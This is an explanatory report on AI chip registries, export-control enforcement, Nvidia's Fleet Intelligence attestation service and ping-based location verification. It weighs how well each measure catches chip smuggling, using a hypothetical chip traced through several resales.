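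An export licence is the chip trade's closest equivalent to a software entitlement. It typically permits a buyer to receive up to a set number of chips, and the regulator has no reason to object if the buyer takes fewer. A regulator could therefore compare deliveries with licensed quantities, much as a software vendor compares installations with entitlements, and run the stricter check on the registry separately.

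Software vendors also keep their own records of what they sold, so the Justice Department could check its licence counts against reports from Microsoft. The equivalent independent record for chips is the maker's sales ledger. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and from server sellers such as Dell and Supermicro, then compare them with the clusters that holders declare. They argue that even a secret government project probably got its chips through a channel that left records. That is plausible for a government that buys from foreign companies, but one with its own chip industry could tell the maker to falsify its ledger.

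The ledger also goes out of date as chips change hands. The maker of chip 0417 would know that it went to a server builder in May 2027. It might learn where the server went next, if only to honour the warranty, but it would have no reason to hear about the university in Spain. Tracing each later sale depends on another company's records, and a smuggler needs only one company in the chain that keeps poor or false records.

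Google and Amazon raise a different problem, because they put most of the chips they design into their own data centres. The maker, owner and holder are the same company, so agreement between its ledger and its declaration proves very little. An independent record would have to come from further up the supply chain, for example from TSMC or, for Google's chips, Broadcom. Convergence Analysis thought that the United States could enforce registration at manufacture by working with only two or three companies, including Nvidia and AMD, but that estimate leaves out companies that keep the chips they design.

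A factory could make extra chips without registering them. Sastry and colleagues call these "ghost chips" and think they are unlikely. A regulator worried about them could put instruments on the manufacturing equipment or look for undeclared purchases of materials. Building a new factory to make them in secret would be far harder, because so few companies can manufacture advanced chips.

### How the proposals differ

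The purpose of each proposal explains much of its design. CNAS wants to catch smugglers, so its registry would cover only exported chips subject to US controls, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces those controls, would keep it. The draft treaty is meant to prevent dangerous training anywhere, so it covers quite small clusters and gives the register to an international body.

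| Proposal | Unit | Threshold or exemption | Who reports | Keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Chip | Individual buyers exempt while they are few | Factories, then owners | Group of governments |
| CNAS | Exported chip | Purchases of 8 or fewer could be exempt | Exporters, then owners | BIS |
| Sastry and colleagues | Chip | Possible exemption for small users, with no number given | Producers, sellers and resellers | Not specified |
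| Scher and Thiergart, chip registry | Chip | None given | Owners or data-centre operators | Central regulator |
| Scher and Thiergart, data-centre registry | Data centre | More than 1 megawatt | Not specified | Central regulator |
| Scher and colleagues | Cluster, with chip identifiers where available | More than 16 H100-equivalents | National governments | International technical body |

The unit could change later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a registry of transfers, to which governments could add a unique ID for every chip. Starting with transfers would be easier, since companies already track what they ship. The registry's keeper would know from these records how many chips each company should have, but not whether the chips in its racks were the ones it had bought.

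The draft treaty measures clusters in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, and bases its registration threshold of 16 on how long training would take. Sixteen H100s running at half their theoretical speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, above which training would need approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, above which the treaty would ban it. Two standard servers of eight H100s each would therefore not have to be registered, but adding a third in the same building would make all 24 chips subject to registration. To stop holders from splitting a large cluster among several buildings, the draft treats chips as one cluster if fast connections link them or if they work together.

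CNAS's suggested exemption would cover a buyer of one eight-chip server. A smuggler could set up a hundred shell companies, have each buy one server, and collect 800 chips without a registry entry. CNAS recognises this danger and would keep the exemption only while small purchases remain a small part of the market.

A data-centre registry would also cover buildings that have no accelerators yet but could take them later. Scher and Thiergart suggest a threshold of 1 megawatt, or about 1,000 H100s, and estimate that there are thousands to tens of thousands of such sites. As chips become more efficient, a fixed threshold in megawatts would allow more computing power to go unregistered. They cite an estimate that computing power per watt grows about 1.6 times each year, so a site just under the threshold could have about 2.6 times as much computing power after two years. The registry's keeper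 would have to lower the threshold regularly to cover the same capability.

Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips rather than data centres. Only a small fraction of data centres are likely to contain accelerators, and improvements in distributed training, which spreads one training run over several sites, may let many small data centres act as one large one. Chips also come from a few factories, whereas almost anyone with money and a power connection can build a data centre.

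They rate the feasibility of both registries as "High", meaning that they know of no major technological obstacle, and estimate that designing and implementing them would take less than a year. The rating assumes political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates. The rating is fair evidence that the database would be easy to build, but almost no evidence that governments would agree to build it or that companies would report honestly.

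The proposals also differ over chips already in use. These make up a shrinking share of the world's AI computing power, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many chips are outside the registry, not on their share of the total. They would give governments 120 days to find and register existing clusters. Shavit expects older chips to matter less over time, but accepts that they limit how small a training run the system could reliably detect.

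*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that a registry should work especially well against distributed training, which is less efficient and so needs more hardware. But newer methods can combine different kinds of chip in one training run, so a company could keep its declared new chips just under a legal limit and exceed it by adding old, unregistered ones. A government that only wants to know which companies can train the most capable models could probably ignore the old chips, since those companies need the newest ones in very large numbers. If the registry has a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, however, whoever runs it would have to take the old chips into account.

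### Reporting rules so far

As of December 2026, no government is publicly known to run a registry of individual AI chips. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking and estimated that there were millions of relevant chips. A government might keep a registry in secret, or could assemble part of one from export licences and chipmakers' ledgers.

The United States came closest with the executive order of October 2023. Companies had to report their large clusters, notify the government before training a very capable model, and share the results of safety tests. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s by the draft treaty's measure. That threshold is more than 6,000 times as high as the treaty's, and the rule covered clusters rather than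 individual chips. BIS had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Another failed rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which BIS issued in January 2025, would have limited how much computing power companies could export to most countries and made reporting a condition of approval for large data-centre operators. The limits would have worked much like entitlements, as ceilings a country could stay below without explanation. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

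Similar rules elsewhere cover only part of what a registry would record. Since 2024, the European Union has required most data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report figures such as energy use, water use and floor area each year. The threshold is half the one Scher and Thiergart suggest, but the reports do not list chips. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. Its officials therefore have a record of declared shipments out of the country, but not of the chips that stay.

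Congress may soon authorise a registry of exported chips. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a June version of the Chip Security Act, would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of each chip's location and current end-user. The department could demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, distributes or guards the chips. It would not have to use this power, and the final text may differ. The bill was not yet law on 4 December, when *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

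Nvidia may build a similar record sooner. On 30 November, it announced that neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which Faisal says can track processors for US government audits. Neither measure would help much with domestic oversight, because Nvidia's requirement applies only to customers abroad and the June amendment's requirements do not cover chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is.

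## Proving which chip is answering

The registry entry for chip 0417 is useful only if an inspector can tell that chip from all others of the same model. Suppose the operator in Ohio secretly sells 0417 and puts a broken chip of the same model in its slot. The site's chip count and the rack's appearance stay the same. Whether an inspector notices the swap depends on what they check, which could be the number printed on the chip, a number that software reports, or a secret key inside the chip.

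### Labels, software identifiers and keys

A printed serial number is easy to copy. The operator could move 0417's label to the broken chip or print a duplicate. Reading the numbers is also slow, because a working accelerator usually sits under a heat sink or a liquid-cooled plate, and an inspector might have to shut down the server to see the chip.

Software can list the identifiers of thousands of chips in minutes. Nvidia's *Get detailed node information*, a technical reference for its monitoring service, lists a serial number and a UUID (universally unique identifier) for each chip, and a separate serial number for the chassis around it. A discovery tool typically gets such numbers from the driver, the program through which the operating system uses the chip. This works well if the holder is honest, but the holder administers the server and could alter any of the software between the chip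 and the inspector's screen. The broken chip could then appear in the list as 0417 without any change to the chip itself.

A secret key is much harder to fake. It is a long number inside the chip that the chip's circuits can use but should never reveal. The chip signs messages with it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without learning the secret key. The broken chip could carry 0417's label and appear under 0417's UUID, but it could not sign as 0417 unless the operator had extracted 0417's key. Researchers have published physical attacks on attestation, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists resistance to tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

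The registry would also need a record of which key belongs to which chip. Nvidia's documented attestation results include a unique device identifier but no field for the printed serial number. If the registry listed 0417 only by its serial number, the maker would have to supply a list matching serial numbers to device identifiers. Without that list, an inspector could learn that a genuine chip had answered but not that it was 0417. The best place to record the match is the factory, before any holder can interfere.

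### How attestation works

Attestation begins when the verifier, the computer that will check the chip's answer, sends the chip a challenge containing a nonce, a random number that should be used only once. A 256-bit nonce has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so an operator who recorded chip 0417's answers before selling it would have practically no chance of holding one that matched a new nonce.

The chip then measures its firmware, the low-level software that starts it and controls its basic functions. The measurement is a hash, a short code computed from the firmware's contents. Changing even one bit produces a different hash, so the verifier can detect an altered version without receiving the firmware.

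Next, the chip uses its secret key *s* to sign a report containing the nonce *n* and the measurements *m*, which produces the signature σ = Sign(*s*; *n*, *m*). The verifier uses the public key *p* to run Verify(*p*; *n*, *m*, σ), which succeeds only if the matching secret key produced σ from the same *n* and *m*. The holder's server carries the report to the verifier, but if it changes *n* or *m*, the check fails.

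Besides a valid signature, the verifier needs evidence that the public key belongs to a chip that Nvidia made, because anyone can generate a pair of keys on a laptop. That evidence is a certificate, a signed statement that links a key to a device. Another Nvidia key signs the chip's certificate, that key has its own certificate, and the chain ends at a root key that the verifier already trusts.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a reference for the results of these checks, shows many ways the chain can fail. The verifier checks whether any certificate has expired and queries an Nvidia service to find out whether the company has revoked it. It sends a nonce with that query too, so that nobody can substitute an answer from before the revocation. It also checks that the firmware identity in the chip's certificate matches the one in the report. If someone extracted a chip's key and Nvidia found out, revoking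 the certificate would make later answers fail, but the chip could still train models.

The verifier then compares the measurements with those in a reference integrity manifest, a signed file in which Nvidia publishes the measurements that an unaltered version of the firmware should produce. The verifier first checks the file's signature and confirms that the file is for the right firmware version. These manifests use the format of the software identification tags in Part 2 of the ISO/IEC standard, but in attestation the chip supplies a signed measurement to compare with the tag.

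Finally, the verifier combines these checks into an overall pass or fail, and also reports the chip's model and whether secure boot and the debugging functions are enabled. Nvidia's cloud verifier, the Remote Attestation Service, issues the result as a signed token, according to Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service. A registry's keeper could therefore confirm that a token came from Nvidia even if the holder delivered it.

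A verifier that does not depend on Nvidia, which both sells the chips and runs the check, is harder to find. Intel's attestation service forwards evidence from Nvidia chips to Nvidia and passes on the answer. Nvidia has also documented a local verifier that customers can run themselves. A registry could run one too, and would then control the challenge and see the chip's report directly. But it would still need Nvidia's certificates and reference values, so it would have to trust that Nvidia had issued keys only to real chips.

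### Fleet Intelligence

For accelerators, the nearest existing equivalent to software discovery is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for the company's data-centre chips. Nvidia designed it largely to help customers find overheating, faulty and idle chips, but it also inventories the chips and checks each one's integrity.

Customers install an agent on each server, much as a company does to list its software, and the agent sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning it cannot change the server's settings, and publishes its source code so that customers can see what it collects. The open code reassures customers more than it reassures a regulator checking on them, because a customer could install a modified copy.

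The customer has to enrol every server. According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, a page of the user guide, an administrator creates an enrolment token on Nvidia's website, installs the agent and runs a command containing the token. The server should appear in the inventory within about five minutes. Nvidia's *Usage*, a guide to the agent's commands, describes one that undoes the enrolment. It deletes the agent's credentials and stops the agent from sending data until someone enrols the server again.

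By default, the agent sends health data every minute, updates the inventory every hour and attests the chips every 24 hours. Nvidia's *Configuration* shows that the customer can change these intervals or turn off the inventory and attestation. These options are reasonable for a customer monitoring its own equipment. But if a regulator relied on the same tool, a holder who had sold some chips could stop the reports and blame a configuration error. The regulator would need a rule that treated a long gap in reports as a discrepancy.

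The customer can download the inventory as a spreadsheet. For each server, it lists the model and number of chips, their serial numbers and UUIDs, the firmware versions and the time of the last integrity check. The result of that check is "Verified", "Unverified", "Degraded", "Pending", "Unsupported" or "Unknown". It also gives the date the server enrolled and, if the customer has removed it, the removal date, so removed servers stay in the record.

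Nvidia's *Get inventory report* also describes an option to have Nvidia sign the spreadsheet. The signature lets a regulator detect any later edits, but it does not make every entry equally reliable.

| Entry | Where it comes from | Value against a dishonest holder |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number and UUID | Software on the holder's server | Low |
| Integrity result | The chip's signature and Nvidia's verifier | High for identity and firmware |
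| Compute zone | Text that the customer enters | None |
| Public internet address | Presumably the agent's connection | Low |
| City, country and coordinates | Not explained in the reference | Unknown |

A signed report may also be incomplete. The customer can filter it by date, group, tag or zone, and nothing in the reference rules out signing a filtered version, so a holder could hand over a genuine, signed list of only half its servers. Having the regulator download the report itself would be safer. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, the reference for connecting other software to the service, describes view-only access keys for the inventory or reports, so a holder could give a regulator one without giving it control of the fleet.

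Older chips are a larger gap. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, but it can attest only Blackwell and newer chips, according to Nvidia's installation guide, *RPM Installation*. At a site with 6,000 Blackwell and 4,000 Hopper chips, the service could attest at most 60% of the inventory, even if the holder enrolled every server. The other 4,000 entries would depend on identifiers reported by the holder's own software, so swapping a Hopper chip would be much easier to hide.

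This limit seems to come from the service rather than the chips. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust* announced a program that collects attestation evidence from H100s and Blackwell chips and sends it to Nvidia's verifier. The company built it for confidential computing, in which hardware protects a customer's data even from the server's operator. The installation guide, by contrast, describes attestation in Fleet Intelligence as applying to machines outside that mode. A registry might therefore be able to attest Hopper chips with a separate tool, but it would have to persuade the chips' holders to run the tool in a suitable configuration.

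### Whether the service measures location

Fleet Intelligence groups servers into "compute zones", which customers choose themselves and are supposed to use for machines in the same place. Nvidia's documentation therefore does not support the inference, in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, that the zones show the software can detect where the hardware is.

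Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* explains that in an earlier version of the service, customers created zones on the website and assigned machines to them. Since version 1.4.2, the administrator has supplied the zone as text when enrolling a server. If the administrator leaves it out, the server appears as "Unassigned". An administrator in Texas could type "Ohio" by mistake or on purpose, and the server would appear under Ohio.

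The inventory report has a separate geolocation entry with a city, a country and coordinates. Nvidia's reference for the report does not explain how the service obtains them. It may derive them from the server's public internet address, which the report also includes. If so, the location could easily be wrong, because many companies send their traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server that may be in another city or country. The agent has a setting for using a proxy.

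Nvidia may also have a better way to locate chips that its documentation does not cover. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* relayed a Reuters report that the software could estimate a chip's location by timing messages between the customer's system and Nvidia's servers. Nvidia had not formally confirmed this at the time. When it expanded its compliance programme in November 2026, Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence as a tool customers can use to verify the "identity and location" of their products. Attestation is good evidence of identity, but a regulator would need to know how Nvidia fills in the coordinates before relying on the location.

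### What a pass proves

When a chip passes, a verifier has good evidence that a genuine chip answered its challenge and that the firmware matched Nvidia's reference values. Nvidia describes the purpose of attestation similarly. This is enough to detect the swap in Ohio, because the broken chip cannot answer as 0417, so 0417 will stop passing unless its new holder cooperates.

Attestation also deals well with duplicate entries, which cause a lot of trouble in software inventories. If two entries have the same attested device identifier, they describe the same chip, whatever names the holder has given the servers. An inspector who visits two halls on different days might count the same chips twice if someone moved them overnight, but a verifier using attestation would see the same identifiers again.

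However, the number of chips that pass is only the minimum number the holder has access to. If 9,700 different chips pass at a site that declared 10,000, the holder has access to at least 9,700 and must explain the other 300. Even if all 10,000 pass, the holder may have another 5,000 in the next hall. The service can't detect those chips if they don't run the agent, because they send nothing to Nvidia.

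Attestation is therefore more useful for enforcing export controls than for domestic oversight or a treaty. An export control official wants to know whether the chips a foreign buyer received are still there, while in the other two cases the greater worry may be an undeclared cluster.

A pass is also evidence only about the moment of the check. With daily checks, someone could unplug a chip just after it passed and have almost 24 hours before it missed the next one. Daily checks would still reveal a missing chip far sooner than the draft treaty's 90-day updates. But a missed check can have innocent causes. The site with 10,000 chips that replaces 500 a year would have about 19 out of service at any time if each replacement took two weeks, and a network fault could make every chip in a hall miss its check.

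A pass also doesn't show that the chip is in the rack where the holder says it is, because the signed answer can reach the verifier from anywhere with a network connection. The detailed results in Fleet Intelligence's inventory report cover the chip's firmware but include no check on the driver, which is one of the programs a dishonest holder might alter to misreport a serial number. A registry's keeper should therefore match entries by the attested identifier and use the reported serial number only as a convenience.

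### From an option to a requirement

When Nvidia announced the service in 2025, it said that the service was optional and that customers would install it themselves. It added that its chips had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. An optional service was of little use against smuggling, because smugglers had no reason to enrol. A chip missing from the inventory was not suspicious, because most honest customers had not enrolled either.

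Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. The wider requirement for neoclouds outside the United States followed on 30 November, a day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress about advanced chips reaching China.

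The requirement makes a chip's absence from Fleet Intelligence more informative. Nvidia can compare its sales to each neocloud with the chips that appear there, and ask about any that do not. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that BIS uses the records in its audits. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, which suggests that the software alone cannot show where every chip is.

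Legitimate sellers have a reason to cooperate. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that his company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for chips. He also worried that the wider set of new American rules would slow business with honest buyers in Malaysia. His willingness to adopt the tool suggests that access to chips may be a strong enough incentive to get the agent installed. The incentive to keep it running is weaker after delivery, because the buyer already has the chips. Nvidia's main leverage would then probably be the buyer's next order.

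Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence monitors over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. On Epoch AI's estimates, that is about 1% of the roughly 10 million that Nvidia had shipped by the end of 2025, and a smaller share after another year of sales. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that leading developers typically trained their models on more than 100,000 H100s, so the service monitors about as many chips as one developer might use for a single model. Nvidia's figure also does not separate the chips that the service can attest from the Hopper chips that it can only list.

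The November requirement should raise the number, but it does not cover chips in the United States or chips that foreign companies and universities buy for their own use. For example, the Spanish university that bought chip 0417 in 2029 would not have to install the agent, because it does not rent out chips.

Judging a measure against smuggling by the share of all chips that it covers may be too harsh. New American rules in November 2026 singled out Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. If most neoclouds in those countries enrolled, the service could be valuable for export controls even if it covered only a small part of the world's accelerators. To assess that, a regulator would need to know how many chips Nvidia's customers in each country have bought and how many of those pass attestation.

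### AMD's chips and TPUs

Fleet Intelligence works only with Nvidia's products. Even if every Nvidia customer enrolled, up to a third of the computing capacity from the five largest chip designers would be outside the service. To treat all accelerators alike, a registry would need comparable evidence from AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei.

For AMD accelerators, a registry's keeper would have to establish whether each chip has its own key, whether AMD will supply a list of the matching public keys, and whether an outsider can send a fresh challenge and check the firmware against published values. Secure startup or an internal identity check would not be enough. The keeper would also need a way to reach chips in a customer's data centre. AMD's sales records could at least provide a separate list of chips that should respond.

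If a TPU in one of Google's own data centres passed the check, the result would be no more independent than Google's own ledger, because Google would also issue the keys and run the verifier. Google has good reasons to identify its chips reliably, if only to manage repairs and keep its cloud secure, but neither those reasons nor better cryptography would make the check independent. For that, the registry would need to get the public keys from earlier in the supply chain, such as from the packaging plant, and send the challenges itself. TPUs that Google sells to other companies would be easier to check, because the company holding them would not control the key records.

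## Checking where chips are

A company can usually trust the locations in its IT asset management (ITAM) records. When a technician sets up a desktop computer, she records which office it is going to, and the company's own network can later show which building it connects from. Staff rarely have a reason to falsify the entry, and a wrong one may mean that somebody spends an hour looking for the computer.

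The keeper of a chip registry has much less reason to trust the holder. The holder supplies the location, runs the network the chip uses, and may profit from a false entry, because a buyer who cannot legally import an accelerator will probably pay extra for one. Attestation alone does not show where a chip is, since a genuine chip can sign its answer from any country. The keeper needs evidence of location that the holder cannot simply type in, so it must either time the chip's reply or send someone to look.

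### Timing a signed reply

In ping-based location verification, a trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server.

If the round trip takes a time *t* and the signal travels at a speed *v*, the signal covers a distance of at most *vt*. It has to travel out and back, so the distance *d* between the server and the chip can be no more than half of that:

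*d* ≤ *vt* / 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond (ms) in a vacuum, so if a signal takes 10 ms to go from the server to the chip and back, the chip is within 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km of the server. Light travels only about 200 km per ms in optical fibre, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km.

The larger limit is safer because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum. The smaller limit holds only if the signal travels through ordinary fibre all the way, and a radio link is faster. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that a chip holder with a private line could avoid many of the detours and queues that delay internet traffic. It would therefore be less safe for a regulator to reduce the limit further to account for those delays.

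The time the chip spends signing also loosens the limit, by 100 km in fibre for every millisecond. The regulator can safely subtract only the shortest time in which that model of chip could sign, because subtracting more could make the chip seem closer than it is.

A holder can easily make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply. A chip 300 km from the server can answer over fibre in about 3 ms, and holding the answer back another 7 ms raises the server's upper bound on its distance from 300 km to 1,000 km. To make the chip seem nearer, the holder would need an answer to arrive sooner than the signal could have travelled. The chip cannot send its answer early, because it does not have the random number until the challenge arrives. A device closer to the server cannot answer in its place without the chip's secret key.

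A fast reply to a server is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply is inconclusive. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 17 ms to answer a server in Singapore, even at the speed of light in a vacuum. If a chip answers that server in 5 ms, it is within 750 km and cannot be in Shenzhen. If it takes 40 ms, it could be up to 6,000 km away, a range that includes most of China as well as Singapore. The chip may have been smuggled, or it may be in the correct building on a congested network.

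### Adding more servers

Each reply time gives a circle around one server, and the chip must be inside all the circles. For example, the reply times might show that the chip is within 1,000 km of each of two servers 1,500 km apart. The circles then overlap in a lens about 500 km wide and 1,320 km long, with about a seventh of the area of either circle. A third server off to one side could shrink the area further. If the holder delays some replies, the circles grow, but the overlap still contains the chip. If the circles do not overlap, either one of the servers is not where the regulator thinks it is, or two devices are using the same key.

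A server 50 km from the declared site is more useful than a dozen on other continents, because only a nearby server can narrow the chip's location to a small circle. IAPS therefore distinguishes between finding a chip that could be anywhere and showing that a chip is not in a forbidden country. The first requires servers in many places and still involves several unsolved problems. The second is easier, and IAPS thought software alone could probably do it for less than $1 million, including setup and several years of maintenance.

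Even the easier task is harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, and light in a vacuum covers the round trip in just under 1 ms, so a server in Hanoi would need a chip's answer within that time to rule out China. If the chip took longer than that to sign its answer, and the regulator could not safely subtract the signing time, even a chip that really was in Hanoi would fail.

IAPS also considered the methods that phones use to find their position.

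| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | 3–100 m | Easy to fake, and signals may not reach into a data centre |
| Nearby networks and radio masts | 50–500 m | Relies on insecure public infrastructure |
| Timed replies | 10–1,000 km | Too coarse to pick out a building |

Faking a GPS signal can cost as little as $200, according to IAPS. The more precise methods help an honest company find a server it has lost track of, but they are poor evidence when the holder wants to hide one.

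Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) more recently estimated that ping-based location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At that accuracy, a regulator could confirm that a chip was in or near Singapore but could not reliably tell which of the island's data centres it was in.

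Timing checks can miss short moves, which is a serious limit for a registry that records sites. When the operator moves chip 0417 perhaps 1,500 km from Ohio to Texas in February 2028, a server near the old site that used to get a reply in 2 ms would have to wait at least 10 ms. IAPS suggests that regulators could look for sudden changes like this, although a new network connection can have the same effect. If the operator moved the chip across the street instead, the reply time would barely change, so it would not reveal that the registry's site entry was wrong.

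EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also reports that Fleet Intelligence times messages. If it does, a regulator would need to know where Nvidia's servers are and how much time the company subtracts for signing.

### How CSET compared the methods

In October 2026, CSET published a study of location checks by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Feldgoise explained in an interview with Tavenner that they had assessed five kinds of method:

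- physical inspections, in which someone visits the site
- mail-in inspections, in which, as the name suggests, the holder sends something to the inspector
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation mechanisms, which include GPS, methods based on the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based location verification

The researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They found that only physical inspections and ping-based location verification met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough.

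Feldgoise did not explain each failure in the interview, but the likely reasons are fairly clear. A chip sent by post shows that the holder had access to it, but not where it normally runs, and a working data centre can hardly post 10,000 chips. A video shows only what the person filming chooses to include. An inventory tool runs on the holder's servers, so the holder can alter its output.

CSET's verdict on inventory tools covers ITAM discovery tools, so if it is right, a regulator cannot rely on them alone to establish where a chip is. They could still support a ping-based system by giving the regulator a list of the chips that should respond. A good inventory could also help explain a missing response, for example by showing that the chip had gone to a repair centre.

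The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to choose between the two methods that passed, physical inspections and ping-based location verification. For each scenario, they modelled each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would probably detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario.

Rough arithmetic shows why the result is plausible. If a visit costs $10,000 and exported chips are at 2,000 sites, the $1 million that IAPS allowed for a timing system would pay for one visit to 100 sites, or 5% of them. For the same money, the timing servers could check every connected chip every day for several years, although investigating failed checks would cost extra.

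The ten million scenarios, however, are combinations of assumptions rather than observations. If the researchers underestimated how often smugglers could defeat the timing check, they may have done so in every scenario. Counting chips found per dollar also ignores which chips each method finds. A visit can reveal a crate of accelerators that nobody has switched on, which a timing server cannot detect. Feldgoise acknowledged that ping-based location verification has serious limitations, and CSET concluded that the best approach would probably combine it with a small number of physical inspections.

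### Using the checks together

Avellar (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, an IAPS guide to measures that the United States could introduce within about a year. The guide recommends on-site inspections mainly for high-risk exports, because they work but take a lot of labour. Timed replies could serve as the first check, and an anomaly would lead to a video or on-site inspection.

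The two studies differ over video inspections. CSET was deciding which methods a company could rely on to satisfy the government, and does not think video is secure enough. Avellar also warns that a holder could stage a walkthrough or generate the footage with AI, but was looking for useful parts of a larger system. If a chip misses its ping because a technician is replacing its cooling plate, a five-minute video call in which the auditor directs the camera may be enough. Video would be a poor way to check a site that the regulator already suspected.

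Using the ping check first could save inspectors work. Suppose 100 of 10,000 exported chips have been smuggled. If none of those 100 can pass the check, and 2% of the other 9,900 fail it for innocent reasons, 298 chips will fail. About one in three of the chips that fail would be smuggled, compared with one in 100 if inspectors picked chips at random.

Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS paper on chip smuggling, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* that BIS had no idea which exported chips to investigate, so even country-level locations would help it separate likely smuggling from ordinary trade. According to Feldgoise, BIS currently relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and overseas checks.

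The example assumes that every chip is switched on and connected, but chips in transit are not. Avellar notes that timing reveals little about where chips are during shipping and warehousing. Chip 0417 leaves the factory in March 2027 but does not start work in Ohio until July, so for four months verifiers would have to rely on delivery records, and perhaps a warehouse visit, to locate it. Smugglers would have good reason to act then, before the chip had responded to a ping from its proper site.

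BIS has too few inspectors for a large programme of visits. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar expects it to remain short of resources even if Congress agrees. She suggests that exporters or accredited private auditors could do some of the checking. Such auditors would be the closest equivalent to the outside firms that check software licences, but no system for accrediting them exists yet.

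### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. That version would have required advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. The mechanisms could include periodic check-ins with a server. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

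The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 also accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved destination. Rehman counts about four options, including ping-based location verification, and reads the bill as requiring only one.

The word "inventories" does not specify who must count the chips. If the holder could count them, a spreadsheet from an ITAM tool might satisfy the law, even though CSET found such tools insufficiently secure. If an outside inspector had to count them, an inventory would be much the same as an audit. Another part of the text supports the stricter reading, because it requires a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The Commerce Department could therefore refuse a list the holder compiled without supervision.

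It is also unclear who would choose the mechanism. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, thinks the Commerce Department would. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which supports the bill, argues that companies could choose the most suitable method for themselves. If they can, some will presumably pick the one that reveals the least.

Rehman's main objection is to the word "periodic", which allows inspections on predictable dates. Suppose a holder has its chips on site for only 65 days a year. An inspector who always came on a known date could find every chip in place. A surprise visit on a random day would have an 82% chance (300 ÷ 365) of finding them gone, and two such visits would have about a 97% chance of catching the holder at least once. The bill does not rule out surprise visits, so the Commerce Department could presumably require them in its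 regulations.

The committee text gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the deadline would be December 2027. The sale of chip 0417 to a server builder in Mexico in May 2027 could happen before any mechanism was compulsory, but its resale to Spain in January 2029 would come well after the deadline. Rehman considers the delay far too long given how fast AI is advancing, and notes that the May 2025 version would have imposed the requirement sooner.

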